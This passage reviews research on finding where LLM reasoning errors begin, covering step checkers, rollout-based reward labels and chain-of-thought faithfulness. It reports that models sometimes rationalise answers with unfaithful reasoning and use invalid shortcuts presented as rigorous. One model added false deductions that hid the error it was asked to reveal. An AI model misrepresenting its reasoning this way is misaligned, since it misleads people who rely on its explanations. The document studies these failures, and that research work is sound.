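The methods so far locate the error and then repair the solution, but Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that the reverse order can work better. They asked six models to name the first wrong step in faulty solutions. They used 1,002 student attempts at grade-school problems, from a set called VtG, and 2,077 model-written solutions from PRM800K. They tested each model under three conditions: with only the problem and the faulty solution, with a reference solution as well, and with a corrected version of the faulty solution. The model wrote the corrected version itself, given the reference solution and instructions to change only what was wrong.

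| Model | VtG: no help | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected | PRM800K: no help | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1% | 58.0% | 64.2% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
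| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The ticket problem shows why a reference solution may help less. If the reference prices all 30 tickets at the child rate, none of its lines corresponds to the faulty algebra. A corrected version of the algebra has the same first two lines and then 12a + 240 − 8a = 296, so a line-by-line comparison locates the error at step 3. Four of the six models did better with the corrected version than with the reference on both sets. LearnLM, which Google built for teaching, gained almost nothing from the corrected version. The paper's introduction says that the correction helps more capable models most, but its conclusion says that it helps smaller models most. The conclusion is right on VtG, but the results on PRM800K show no clear pattern.

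To write the corrected line, however, a model must have detected, at least implicitly, that the original is wrong. Finding and repairing an error therefore depend on each other, and can't always be separated as they were in the 2023 experiment. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the faulty step in its "corrected" version and added false deductions later to reach the reference answer, which hid the error it was supposed to reveal. In one such case, it did the same step correctly when it solved the problem on its own.

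A model's ability to solve problems did not reliably predict its ability to find the error in someone else's attempt. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved 87 per cent of the PRM800K problems, more than any other model, yet located only 22 per cent of the errors without help. Srivatsa and colleagues also found that models marked misreadings of the question much later than they occurred, too late for the marks to be used in repair. The method also needs a reference solution, which is missing when people most want to know whether a model's reasoning is right.

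### What a location leaves out

People who debug a long solution need to trace a suspicious line back to its source. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a display built for this. It splits the reasoning into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one relies on. It then checks factual claims against web searches and translates logical steps into formulas for a formal verifier.

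The display colours suspect steps red and draws arcs from them to the later steps they affect. A sound step that relies on a faulty one gets a red outline. If the checks worked perfectly on the ticket solution, step 3 would be red and steps 4 and 5 would have red outlines. A user who started from the impossible 5.09 could then follow the arcs back to the expansion.

On 13 long solutions, ReasonDiag caught 80 per cent of the faulty sentences, but about 69 per cent of its flags were false alarms. GPT-5, with the prompt from the BIG-Bench Mistake experiment, caught 66 per cent, and 57 per cent of its flags were false alarms. These figures cover every error, including ones the model later corrected, so they aren't comparable with scores for naming the first wrong step. In one solution, ReasonDiag's fact-checker wrongly rejected a single claim about sums of consecutive integers, so the display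 flagged 18 steps in a row. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, and rely on users to trace such a run of flags back to its first step and dismiss it.

Sixteen people tried the display on two solutions in sessions of about 50 minutes. On a seven-point scale, they rated it, on average, 6.25 for locating faulty steps and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. One participant complained that dense links made it impossible to tell which steps were connected. The ratings show that people liked the display, but the paper describes no comparison group that read plain text, so they don't show whether it made people more accurate. The randomised study by Zhou and colleagues is better evidence that a display can help.

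Several participants wanted more than the location of an error. One commented that the display "only marks it but does not resolve it". Chen and colleagues observed that users could diagnose a factual error at once from the evidence beside it, but needed more time, and sometimes subject knowledge, to explain a logical error.

A step label doesn't include the reason for the error or the correct replacement. A model told only to write a different step 3 for the ticket problem could produce 12a + 30 − 8a = 296, which is also wrong. In the 2023 experiment, PaLM 2 received the preceding steps but no explanation of the mistake. The models in Thought-ICS gave a reason when they identified a faulty thought, but the repair prompt contained only the steps they had kept.

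## Why an error can begin before the step where it shows

A repair has to start from the first wrong step, but a checker may notice the error only at a later step, as a casual reader of the ticket solution does. The gap between the first wrong step and the exposure step can have several causes, and a check that closes the gap in one case may do nothing in another.

### How the gap arises

One cause is a false step that looks correct. Chen and colleagues describe a mathematics student who used ReasonDiag to examine a 97-step calculation. The model had written that it would borrow one from the thousands but left the thousands digit unchanged. Borrowing mistakes later led to impossible values, such as 10 for a single digit, and each time the model went back to adjust earlier digits. The display showed that the final answer depended on an error, and the student followed the links back from that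 answer to the digit that should have changed.

A model can also start treating its own guess as fact. In Chen and colleagues' second case, the question was how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. DeepSeek-R1 first qualified its baseball statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the statistics as established, although the model had no new evidence. A checker could reasonably accept the tentative step and mark the later one that drops the doubt, even though the error began in the tentative step.

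A model can also misread the problem. Suppose it opens the ticket solution with "there are 30 children and a adults". Then 12a + 240 = 296, so 12a = 56 and a ≈ 4.67. Each line after the first follows from the one before, so a checker who compares only neighbouring lines finds nothing wrong until the answer isn't a whole number. She can find the original error only by going back to the problem, where 30 is the total number of people. The models that Srivatsa and colleagues tested also marked misreadings at a later step than the one where they occurred.

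Sometimes no written line is false. Suppose a model has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n:

1. If n is even, then n² is even too.
2. The sum of two even numbers is even.
3. So n² + n is even for every whole number n.

All three lines are true, including the conclusion, but the proof doesn't cover odd numbers. A checker can flag line 3 because the first two lines don't establish it. The missing case belongs before line 3, where there is no line to mark. The formal check in ReasonDiag is meant to catch such gaps. It fails any step that relies on an unstated assumption, even a minor one. That strictness probably contributes to the display's many false alarms, because sound arguments often leave small assumptions unstated.

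A plan can also be permissible and still fail to produce the answer. Suppose the model tries to solve the ticket problem from the takings alone. It writes 12a + 8c = 296, where c is the number of children, simplifies this to 3a + 2c = 74, and lists the thirteen pairs that fit. It can't tell from the takings which pair is correct, so it picks 10 adults and 22 children. That choice is its first false line, but the cause is the earlier plan, which left out the number of people.

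### Separating inherited errors from new ones

The gap can also grow because valid steps carry an error forward, as step 4 of the ticket solution does. If a checker marks such a step as an ordinary mistake, the repairer is sent to a line whose algebra is correct. But accepting the step leaves a false statement unmarked.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, handle this by linking each step to its premises. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps from which a checker can verify it, so removing any one of them would make the step impossible to verify. Their method has three stages:

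1. A language model identifies the premises of each step.
2. The model checks each step for miscalculations by looking at that step alone, and for faulty inferences by comparing it with its premises. A step that fails has a native error, meaning a new one.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed its own checks but depends on a faulty step, the program labels it an accumulation error, meaning an inherited one.

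In the ticket solution, steps 3, 4 and 5 each depend on the step before. If the checks work, they will show a new error in step 3 and inherited errors in steps 4 and 5. If step 4 had been "so 11a = 66", it would contain a second new error, because 66 doesn't follow even from the faulty equation.

To test the method, the team used a small Llama model's solutions to problems from four mathematics collections. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they disagreed with four of its premise labels and five of its error labels. The following figures show how often two larger models classified steps correctly in solutions to GSM8K problems with wrong answers:

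| Model | Context for each check | Correct steps | New errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The improvement on new errors suggests that irrelevant earlier lines distract a model from the step it is checking. The larger improvement on inherited errors is harder to interpret. When the model saw all earlier steps, it had to choose the label itself and got no credit for calling an inherited error a new one, whereas in the premise-based method a program applied the definition. Some of the rise from about 12 per cent may therefore come from better labelling of steps the model already considered wrong.

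The links don't help locate an original error that the model misses. If the model accepts the expansion in step 3, it also accepts steps 4 and 5. The links can also be wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues worry most about missing links, because a step is hard to verify without all its premises. They consider an extra link harmless for verification, but under their own rule, an extra link to a faulty step would cause a sound step to be classed as an inherited error. On competition problems from MATH, GPT-4o found about 90 per cent of the true premises, but only 69 per cent of the links it proposed were right.

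### The same gap in software

Programmers face a similar gap between a mistake and its visible effect. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, calls a mistake in the code a defect. When the defect is executed under the right conditions, some of the program's values become wrong, which he calls an infection. The infection can spread through later computations until it causes a failure, an error visible from outside the program, but later code may also mask or correct it first. Finding the source is laborious because a run can pass through billions of states, and the single compiler state Zeller shows has 42,991 variables.

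His worked example, from *When Abstraction Fails* (2005), is a short program that sorts numbers. Given 9, 8 and 7, it correctly prints 7, 8 and 9, but given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. The defect is in line 35, which gives the sorting routine a list length that is one too high, so the routine also sorts whatever value comes next in memory. In the successful run, this value was 1961, which went to the end of the list and never appeared in the output. In the failed run, it was 0, which went to the front. As in the two versions of the ticket problem, the same mistake occurred both times but showed in only one result.

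Even in so short a program, it's debatable which line is wrong. The programmer could correct line 35 or redefine the sorting routine to expect a number one higher than the length of the list. Zeller concludes that locating a defect requires a specification of what each part of the program should do. This problem usually doesn't arise in mathematical reasoning, because a false equation is false whatever its writer intended. But where to mark an omission or a poor plan depends on how the solution should have gone.

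Zeller also argues that the only way to prove a line caused a failure is to change it and see the failure disappear. That proof requires repeatable runs. A language model usually samples its text at random, so a new continuation can reach a different answer even if the suspect step stays the same. One success after a change is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a program.

Hardware bugs can also show up after the step that caused them. *Pecker* (2026), which presents a method for locating bugs in circuits that store values between clock cycles, gives an example in which a faulty line executes in one cycle and affects the output in the next.

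### Testing each step against the next one

Wang and colleagues propose using later steps as evidence about earlier ones. Their method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), tests each step in two directions. For step i, the results are:

- Iᵢ = 1 if the problem and the accepted earlier steps support step i, and 0 otherwise (incoming support)
- Oᵢ = 1 if step i is a valid basis for step i + 1, and 0 otherwise (outgoing compatibility)

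A forward-only checker uses just the first test and stops at the earliest step with Iᵢ = 0. Wang and colleagues call this position τ_seq. They also define a mismatch set, M, which contains every step that passes the incoming test but fails the outgoing one. A checker using both tests stops at

τ_exp = the earliest i for which Iᵢ = 0 or i is in M

If no step qualifies, the position is infinite.

The first theorem is that τ_exp is never later than τ_seq and is sometimes earlier. It can't be later because the τ_exp checker stops for every reason that the forward-only τ_seq checker does, plus one more. In Wang and colleagues' example where it is earlier, every incoming test passes but one outgoing test fails, so only the τ_exp checker stops.

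According to the second theorem, no rule based only on incoming tests can always find τ_exp. The proof uses two hypothetical solutions whose steps all pass the incoming test. The first step of one solution fails the outgoing test, while every step of the other passes it. A rule based only on the incoming results must give the same answer for both solutions, so it is wrong about at least one.

Both proofs are correct, but they follow almost directly from the definitions. Since τ_exp depends on outgoing tests, it's unsurprising that it can't always be calculated without them. Neither theorem concerns the first wrong step, and Wang and colleagues accept that τ_exp may not be where the error began.

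### Whether a strict check would close the gap

How much the theorems show depends on what "support" means, which Wang and colleagues describe only as "semantic-logical support". If it means strict entailment, a step passes only if it must be true given the problem and the earlier steps. The faulty expansion would then fail in step 3, and a forward-only checker would stop where the error begins.

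Under this reading, the example for the first theorem contains no error. Every step passes the incoming test, so every step is true, and the failed outgoing test is a false alarm. This could easily happen in a sound solution. For example, if the model wrote that 30 is even and then correctly expanded the bracket, the statement about 30 would fail the outgoing test because the expansion follows from an earlier line.

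For a false deduction, then, the gap exists only if the checker makes mistakes or settles for plausibility. Otherwise, it takes an omission, which leaves no false line to reject, or a poor choice that isn't false, such as working from the takings alone. Language models used as checkers do make mistakes, and solutions do contain omissions and poor plans, so Wang and colleagues are addressing a real problem. But their theorems don't show that the outgoing test solves it. Three versions of the ticket solution show how the test can mislead, add nothing or help:

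| Solution | Checker | First wrong step | Incoming test alone stops at | Both tests stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Strict | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Original | Plausibility only | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Step 4 is "so 4a = 56", step 5 is "so a = 14" | Overlooks the faulty expansion but makes no other mistake | 3 | Never | 3 |

With a strict checker, the outgoing test flags step 2 even though it is correct, because the faulty expansion that comes next does not follow from it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch at step i may mean that the error is in step i, in step i + 1, or in a smaller inference that the text does not spell out.

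In the second row, the outgoing test adds nothing because step 3 supports step 4 and step 4 supports step 5, so the mismatch set is empty. This kind of error, whose consequences all follow consistently, is what motivates the method, but the test compares each step only with the next one.

The test is useful in the third row, where the model expands the bracket incorrectly but then continues as if it had expanded it correctly. A lenient reader accepts each line because 4a = 56 fits the problem, but comparing steps 3 and 4 shows that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3.

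### How PRO looks for the origin

PRO doesn't simply report τ_exp. It uses the two tests to find a suspicious place and then considers other possible origins:

1. A language model tests the steps in order, in both directions, and flags the first one that fails the incoming test or shows a lasting mismatch.
2. To decide whether a mismatch is lasting, the model breaks that step and the next into smaller pieces and tests them again. If the mismatch disappears, it continues down the solution.
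3. Once it has flagged a step, the model reads the whole solution and proposes possible origins. It keeps a shortlist of up to five, including the flagged step.
4. It rewrites each candidate and tests the new version in both directions.
5. It chooses one candidate, taking into account their order, the flagged position and the results of the rewrites. If it fails to name a valid candidate, PRO reports the flagged step.

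With a lenient checker, the first stage flags step 5 of the ticket solution. The procedure then finds the origin only if the model proposes step 3 as a candidate and chooses it. The rewriting test may not help, because the later steps inherited the error. A correct step 3, 12a + 240 − 8a = 296, no longer supports the old step 4, 11a = 56, so a good repair could fail the outgoing test as Wang and colleagues describe it. The model can still choose step 3 on other grounds, but it then relies on its own judgement of the whole solution.

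In one medical example, PRO places the error at step 2, matching the reference label, while a forward-only method places it at step 5. The question asks what is damaging the insulin-producing cells in the pancreas of a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 contain plausible facts about immunity, and step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug that increases urine production and beta cells make insulin. It's not obvious from the description why the claim in step 2 would lead to the confusion about furosemide, so step 5 may be a second mistake instead of a consequence of the first.

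### What the PRO experiments found

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with several methods, including a forward-only one called Graph of Verification (GoV), using the same language models for both. Their first test set was the 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench. For the second, they took 225 medical reasoning traces and made a corrupted copy of each. The results show how often each method named the exact first wrong step in faulty solutions, and how often it accepted sound ones:

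| Test set | Model | Errors located: GoV | Errors located: PRO | Sound solutions accepted: GoV | Sound solutions accepted: PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-32B | 68.12% | 68.12% | 94.82% | 94.30% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-72B | 71.01% | 76.81% | 97.41% | 90.67% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.71% | 80.68% | 95.34% | 95.34% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 68.60% | 70.53% | 93.26% | 92.75% |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-32B | 27.56% | 40.00% | 81.78% | 71.11% |
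| Medical | Qwen2.5-72B | 28.89% | 38.22% | 80.44% | 72.44% |
| Medical | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.78% | 42.22% | 59.11% | 48.89% |
| Medical | Llama 3.3 70B | 12.44% | 27.11% | 88.44% | 86.67% |

On GSM8K, PRO's results in locating errors range from a tie to a gain of 5.8 percentage points. The percentages imply 207 faulty solutions and 193 sound ones, so the largest gain is 12 more errors located. With the model that showed this gain, PRO also wrongly faulted 13 more sound solutions. These are grade-school problems, where an error probably often shows soon after it begins.

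On the medical traces, PRO located 8 to 15 percentage points more of the errors than GoV, but it accepted fewer sound traces with every model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it wrongly faulted just over half of the sound traces, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that PRO retains reliable recognition of correct reasoning. PRO still scores higher than GoV with all four models on the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which Wang and colleagues use as their combined score. But half of the traces were faulty by design, and the extra false alarms would matter more if most solutions were sound.

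The third test was an arithmetic task called Number Triangle Summation, in which the researchers could vary the depth of the reasoning. With Llama 3.3 70B, PRO did slightly worse than GoV at depth 2 and increasingly better after that:

| Depth | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.40% | 98.37% |
| 4 | 90.59% | 94.13% |
| 6 | 72.30% | 79.82% |
| 8 | 46.62% | 56.54% |

Wang and colleagues attribute PRO's growing advantage on deeper problems to the greater distance an error can travel. The results fit this explanation, but the advantage could also grow because deeper problems contain more steps to check and PRO gives each suspicious solution extra rounds of checking. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving GoV the same number of model calls as PRO and varying only the distance between the error and its first visible effect. A reliable calculator could reject any false sum on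 the line where it occurs, so the task tests how well a method copes with an unreliable checker.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of PRO to see what each contributed, using Qwen2.5-32B on ProcessBench. The full method located 68.12 per cent of errors, and a bare version without the outgoing test, the closer inspection of mismatches or the final choice among candidates located 56.28 per cent. Removing only the closer inspection from the full method reduced the figure to 50.72 per cent, and removing only the final choice reduced it to 44.93 per cent. Both partial versions did worse than the bare one, so using outgoing evidence seems to lower accuracy unless something corrects the mistakes it introduces. One likely reason is that the outgoing test tends to flag the sound step just before an error, as in the strict check of the ticket solution.

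### Origins outside the written solution

All these methods search the text for the origin of an error, but the written steps may not have produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it misrepresents how the model reached its conclusion. Correcting a line in such a chain may leave the answer unchanged.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that begin before the step where they show. They asked models the same comparison in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it should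 have answered yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

A checker could mark that argument as the first wrong step. But if the model was already inclined to answer no, refuting the argument might only lead it to produce another. The inclination doesn't appear in the solution, and a reader can see it only by comparing the answers to both questions.

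The team tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and it did worse on the question whose right answer went against that leaning. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

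Arcuschin and colleagues say they haven't established what causes the pattern. Changing the order of the names might change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reason from those facts to its answer. They think rationalisation is more likely, in part because they could partially predict the model's leaning from its internal activity before the reasoning began. That evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the written steps had no effect.

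They also found what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts in solutions to hard mathematics problems. A model uses a clearly invalid step to reach a correct answer and presents it as part of a rigorous argument. In a separate run, the same model classifies the step as illogical. A checker can therefore locate this kind of error in the text, but marking the step doesn't show how the model reached the right answer.

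Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested more directly whether written steps affect the answer. They took solutions in which a model had reached the right answer and altered one step, for example by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong option. They then deleted everything after the altered step and had the model continue. If it still reached the right answer, that step had not determined the result. The following figures show how often the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer:

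| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (subject knowledge) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, written steps mattered more on tasks the model found harder. This was clearest when numbers in the arithmetic were altered. Gemma followed the altered numbers to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 64.5 per cent on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. The size of the numerical error hardly affected these rates. The DeepSeek model, which had learned from a reasoning model, followed far fewer of the altered steps, and its rates did not rise steadily with difficulty.

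How often Gemma followed an alteration also depended on its position. Across all tests, Gemma followed 33.5 per cent of alterations made a quarter of the way through the solution and 22.5 per cent of those made three-quarters of the way through. Jia and Mu attribute part of this difference to the number of steps remaining after the alteration.

The experiment altered correct steps in successful solutions, so it doesn't directly show how often correcting a wrong step would fix a failed solution. The models were also small, and some of the labels are uncertain. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the altered step in 24 per cent of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44 per cent according to the original labels. The rate was still higher than for the other two tests, so the general pattern held.

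These results suggest that correcting a written step is most likely to change the answer when the task is hard for the model and later steps depend on the corrected line. Jia and Mu found that continuations ending in a wrong answer reused more of the altered text than those that ignored it. A checker can look for similar reuse in an ordinary solution. In the ticket problem, the faulty equation gives exactly 5.09, so the expansion in step 3 probably produced the wrong answer.

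## Which step to blame for a failed result

The first wrong step in a failed solution may not have caused the failure. Jia and Mu's models often ignored an altered line and still reached the right answer, and an error in an ordinary solution can be just as harmless. To blame a step for a result, we have to ask how the rest of the solution would have gone without it.

### When the first wrong step isn't decisive

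A model may correct its first error and then make another. Suppose it wrongly expands the bracket in the ticket problem, notices the mistake, and correctly writes 4a = 56, but then divides incorrectly and gets a = 13. The wrong answer comes from the division, even though the expansion was the first wrong step.

An error can also be irrelevant to the answer. For example, a model might state a wrong average ticket price at the start and never use it. If the model also gets the expansion wrong, correcting the average price leaves the answer at 5.09.

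Two errors can cancel each other out. If the model swaps the prices and writes 8a + 12(30 − a) = 296, where a is the number of adults, it gets a = 16. If it then treats a as the number of children and reports 16 children and 14 adults, the answer is right. Correcting only one error would make the answer wrong.

Finally, a solution can contain two errors that are each enough to make the result wrong. Suppose the model expands the bracket wrongly and, at the end, reports the number of children instead of adults. Correcting only the expansion gives 16, and correcting only the mix-up gives 5.09. Both answers are wrong, so neither error seems decisive. But if the model rewrites everything after the corrected expansion, it may well not repeat the mix-up, in which case the expansion error is decisive.

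### Blame by replacement

The usual test of blame follows the second approach and has the model write a fresh ending after the replaced step. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, define the root cause of a failure as the earliest step whose replacement can rescue the result in this way:

k = min { j : there is a replacement s′ⱼ such that 1(R(T, j, s′ⱼ)) = 1 }

Here T is the failed solution. R(T, j, s′ⱼ) is the new solution that keeps steps 1 to j − 1, replaces step j with s′ⱼ, and resamples everything after it. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues take the minimum because a repair may work at several steps, and they treat the later of these steps as consequences of the first.

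The formula can identify a correct step as the root cause. Step 1 of the ticket solution, "let a be the number of adults", is fine. But if the model replaces it with "let c be the number of children" and goes on to solve the problem, the formula gives step 1 as the root cause. The same happens whenever a different first step could lead to the right answer. Zhu and colleagues use only problems that the same model has both solved and failed within eight attempts. The successful solution begins with a step that can lead to the right answer, so, taken literally, the formula places the root cause at step 1 for every problem in their data.

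Blaming only wrong steps would help, but not enough. In the solution with the wrong average price, a model that corrects the average and rewrites the steps after it may also expand the bracket correctly. The test would then identify the harmless remark about the average as the cause of the failure, because rewriting the later steps removed the real error.

The HPFA algorithm avoids this collapse because it searches in a different order from the formula. A language model breaks the failed solution and a successful one into small steps, merges the steps they share, and records which steps depend on which. The search starts from the successful answer, moves back to the nearest shared step, and tries to repair the steps that follow from that step in the failed solution. If no repair works, the search moves further back. For the ticket solution, with a reference that uses the same algebra, the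 nearest shared step is step 2 and the first candidate for repair is step 3. The algorithm stops at the first successful repair, so it tends to find a late recoverable step and never checks whether repairing an earlier one would also work.

After five rounds of search, repairs at the steps HPFA chose succeeded on 64.6 per cent of failed solutions to MATH problems. Without the dependency links, the figure was 54.9 per cent, and the better of two rival methods reached 30.9 per cent. On the shorter solutions to GSM8K problems, the links lowered success from 81.4 to 76.9 per cent. The chosen steps were therefore useful places to restart, but they did not necessarily contain the errors. Zhu and colleagues do not compare HPFA with a method that always restarts from step 1, which would get a complete new attempt every time.

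### The largest fall in the success rate

A better approach is to measure how much each step changes the chance of success. Let Vₜ be the share of rollouts that reach the right answer from the prefix ending at step t, with V₀ for the bare problem. Step t then causes a fall of

Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ

and the blame goes to the step with the largest fall. Here are some invented figures for the ticket solution:

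| Rollouts start from | Share that succeed | Fall due to the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| The bare problem | 70% | – |
| After step 1 | 70% | 0 points |
| After step 2 | 65% | 5 points |
| After step 3 | 15% | 50 points |
| After step 4 | 10% | 5 points |
| After step 5 | 0% | 10 points |

The largest fall is at step 3, the faulty expansion. A few rollouts still succeed after it because the model sometimes goes back and corrects the equation. The falls add up to the whole loss of 70 points, so they show how much each step contributed as well as which contributed most. Under the earliest-recoverable-step formula, step 1 would get the blame instead. A fresh step 1 would lead to a correct solution about 70 per cent of the time, so with five tries, at least one would succeed 99.8 per cent of the time.

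These percentages must be estimated from samples. With N rollouts, the standard error of an estimated success rate V is √(V(1 − V)/N). At V = 65 per cent and eight rollouts, that is 17 points, so the estimate could easily come out at 50 or 80 per cent. A fall of 50 points would usually still be noticeable, but the five-point fall at step 2 would not. For that fall to be even twice its standard error, each prefix would need about 700 rollouts.

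The result depends on which model writes the rollouts, however many are sampled. A model that rereads its work might recover from the faulty expansion 60 per cent of the time, so its success rate would barely fall at step 3. If a model solves the problem only 2 per cent of the time, its success rate has little room to fall at any step.

The largest fall in success rate can even come at a correct step. Suppose a model often expands brackets wrongly but is good at arithmetic. Its success rate might fall sharply at step 2, where it writes an equation with a bracket that it then has to expand. Pricing every ticket at the child rate would have avoided the expansion. Step 2 did make failure more likely for this model, which is useful to know when choosing a strategy, but it would be false to label the step incorrect in training data.

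### Step labels made from rollouts

Rollouts are nevertheless an attractive source of training labels, because a program can produce them without human annotators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. For each step, a model wrote eight completions, and a program compared their answers with the known one. The team describe two ways to turn the eight results into a label:

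- The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer.
- The hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does.

Math-Shepherd trained its process reward model (PRM) on hard labels because these fit the standard way of training a language model. The dataset contained about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

In the invented example, the soft labels would average 0.15 after step 3 and show most of the fall, but the hard labels would often miss it. If each completion after step 3 has a 15 per cent chance of success, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one of eight succeeds and the faulty expansion gets a good label. The first bad label would be at step 3 in 27 per cent of cases, at step 4 in 31 per cent and at step 5 in 41 per cent. Hard labels would therefore usually put the error too late, even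 though the program checks every answer correctly.

Sampling from every prefix also takes a lot of compute. OmegaPRM, a 2024 method, reduces this with a binary search. It samples from the middle of the solution, moves to the second half if any rollout succeeds and to the first half if none does, and repeats. For a 32-step solution, it samples from about five places instead of 32. But if even one lucky rollout recovers from an error in the first half, the search moves to the second half and misses that error.

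Math-Shepherd acknowledges that its definition introduces noise, but reports that the labels were good enough to train a useful PRM. In one test, a LLaMA2 model with 70 billion parameters wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the PRM chose one solution per problem. Its choice was correct for 44.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 40.4 per cent for an ORM and 39.4 per cent for majority voting.

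A process reward model (PRM) can fail to find the faulty step in most of the incorrect solutions it checks. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports ProcessBench results for a 7-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd PRM. On solutions that contained an error, the model identified the faulty step 32.4 per cent of the time for GSM8K problems and 14.2 per cent for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

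### Why rollouts mislabel steps, and an attempt to correct them

Xie and colleagues divide the labelling mistakes into false positives, where a wrong step gets a good label because the model recovers from the error, and false negatives, where a correct step gets a bad label because the model makes a mistake later. False negatives can be very common on hard problems. If rollouts from a correct prefix succeed only 5 per cent of the time, all eight rollouts fail about two-thirds of the time.

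On part of PRM800K's test set, hard labels matched human labels between 61.0 and 66.5 per cent of the time, depending on which of seven Qwen2.5 models wrote the rollouts. Larger models did not reliably give better labels. The general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters matched human labels 63.1 per cent of the time, less often than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion (66.5 per cent).

Their correction has two parts. First, another language model checks each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrects the one being labelled. If it finds one, the rollout counts as a failure for the labelled step, because its success shows that the model recovered, not that the step was sound. For example, a rollout containing "wait, the 8 should multiply the a as well" would no longer count in favour of step 3, but one that continued with 4a = 56 without mentioning the error still would.

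Second, the team train a PRM on the filtered labels and have it score the same steps. When its score r differs from the current label y by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label:

new label = r if |r − y| > δ, and y otherwise

They then retrain the PRM, and repeat this for three rounds with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The ProcessBench score is an average over four sets of problems and combines accuracy on faulty and sound solutions. The last column is the average share of correct answers when the PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem in GSM8K, MATH and two other sets.

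| Training labels | ProcessBench score | Correct answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing self-corrected successes | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After revising labels as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The middle ProcessBench score seems slightly too low, since the accuracies listed beside it imply about 47. The improvement in locating errors is large either way. The improvement in choosing solutions is less impressive than it looks, because majority voting got 75.8 per cent without a PRM and taking one solution got 72.7. With uncorrected rollout labels, using the PRM to choose gave worse results than taking one solution.

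In one of the paper's examples, the corrections remove a false positive. A solution to a problem about the prime factors of 10,101 treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw rollout labels gave this step a score of 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after the first correction and to 35.8 after the second.

The second correction relies on the PRM being right more often than the label when the two strongly disagree. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first correction. But with the judge model they used for training, the filtered labels matched human ones only 66.7 to 69.3 per cent of the time. The results suggest that the revision helped anyway, but it could still entrench the PRM's consistent mistakes by turning them into labels for the next round.

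### Solutions that correct themselves

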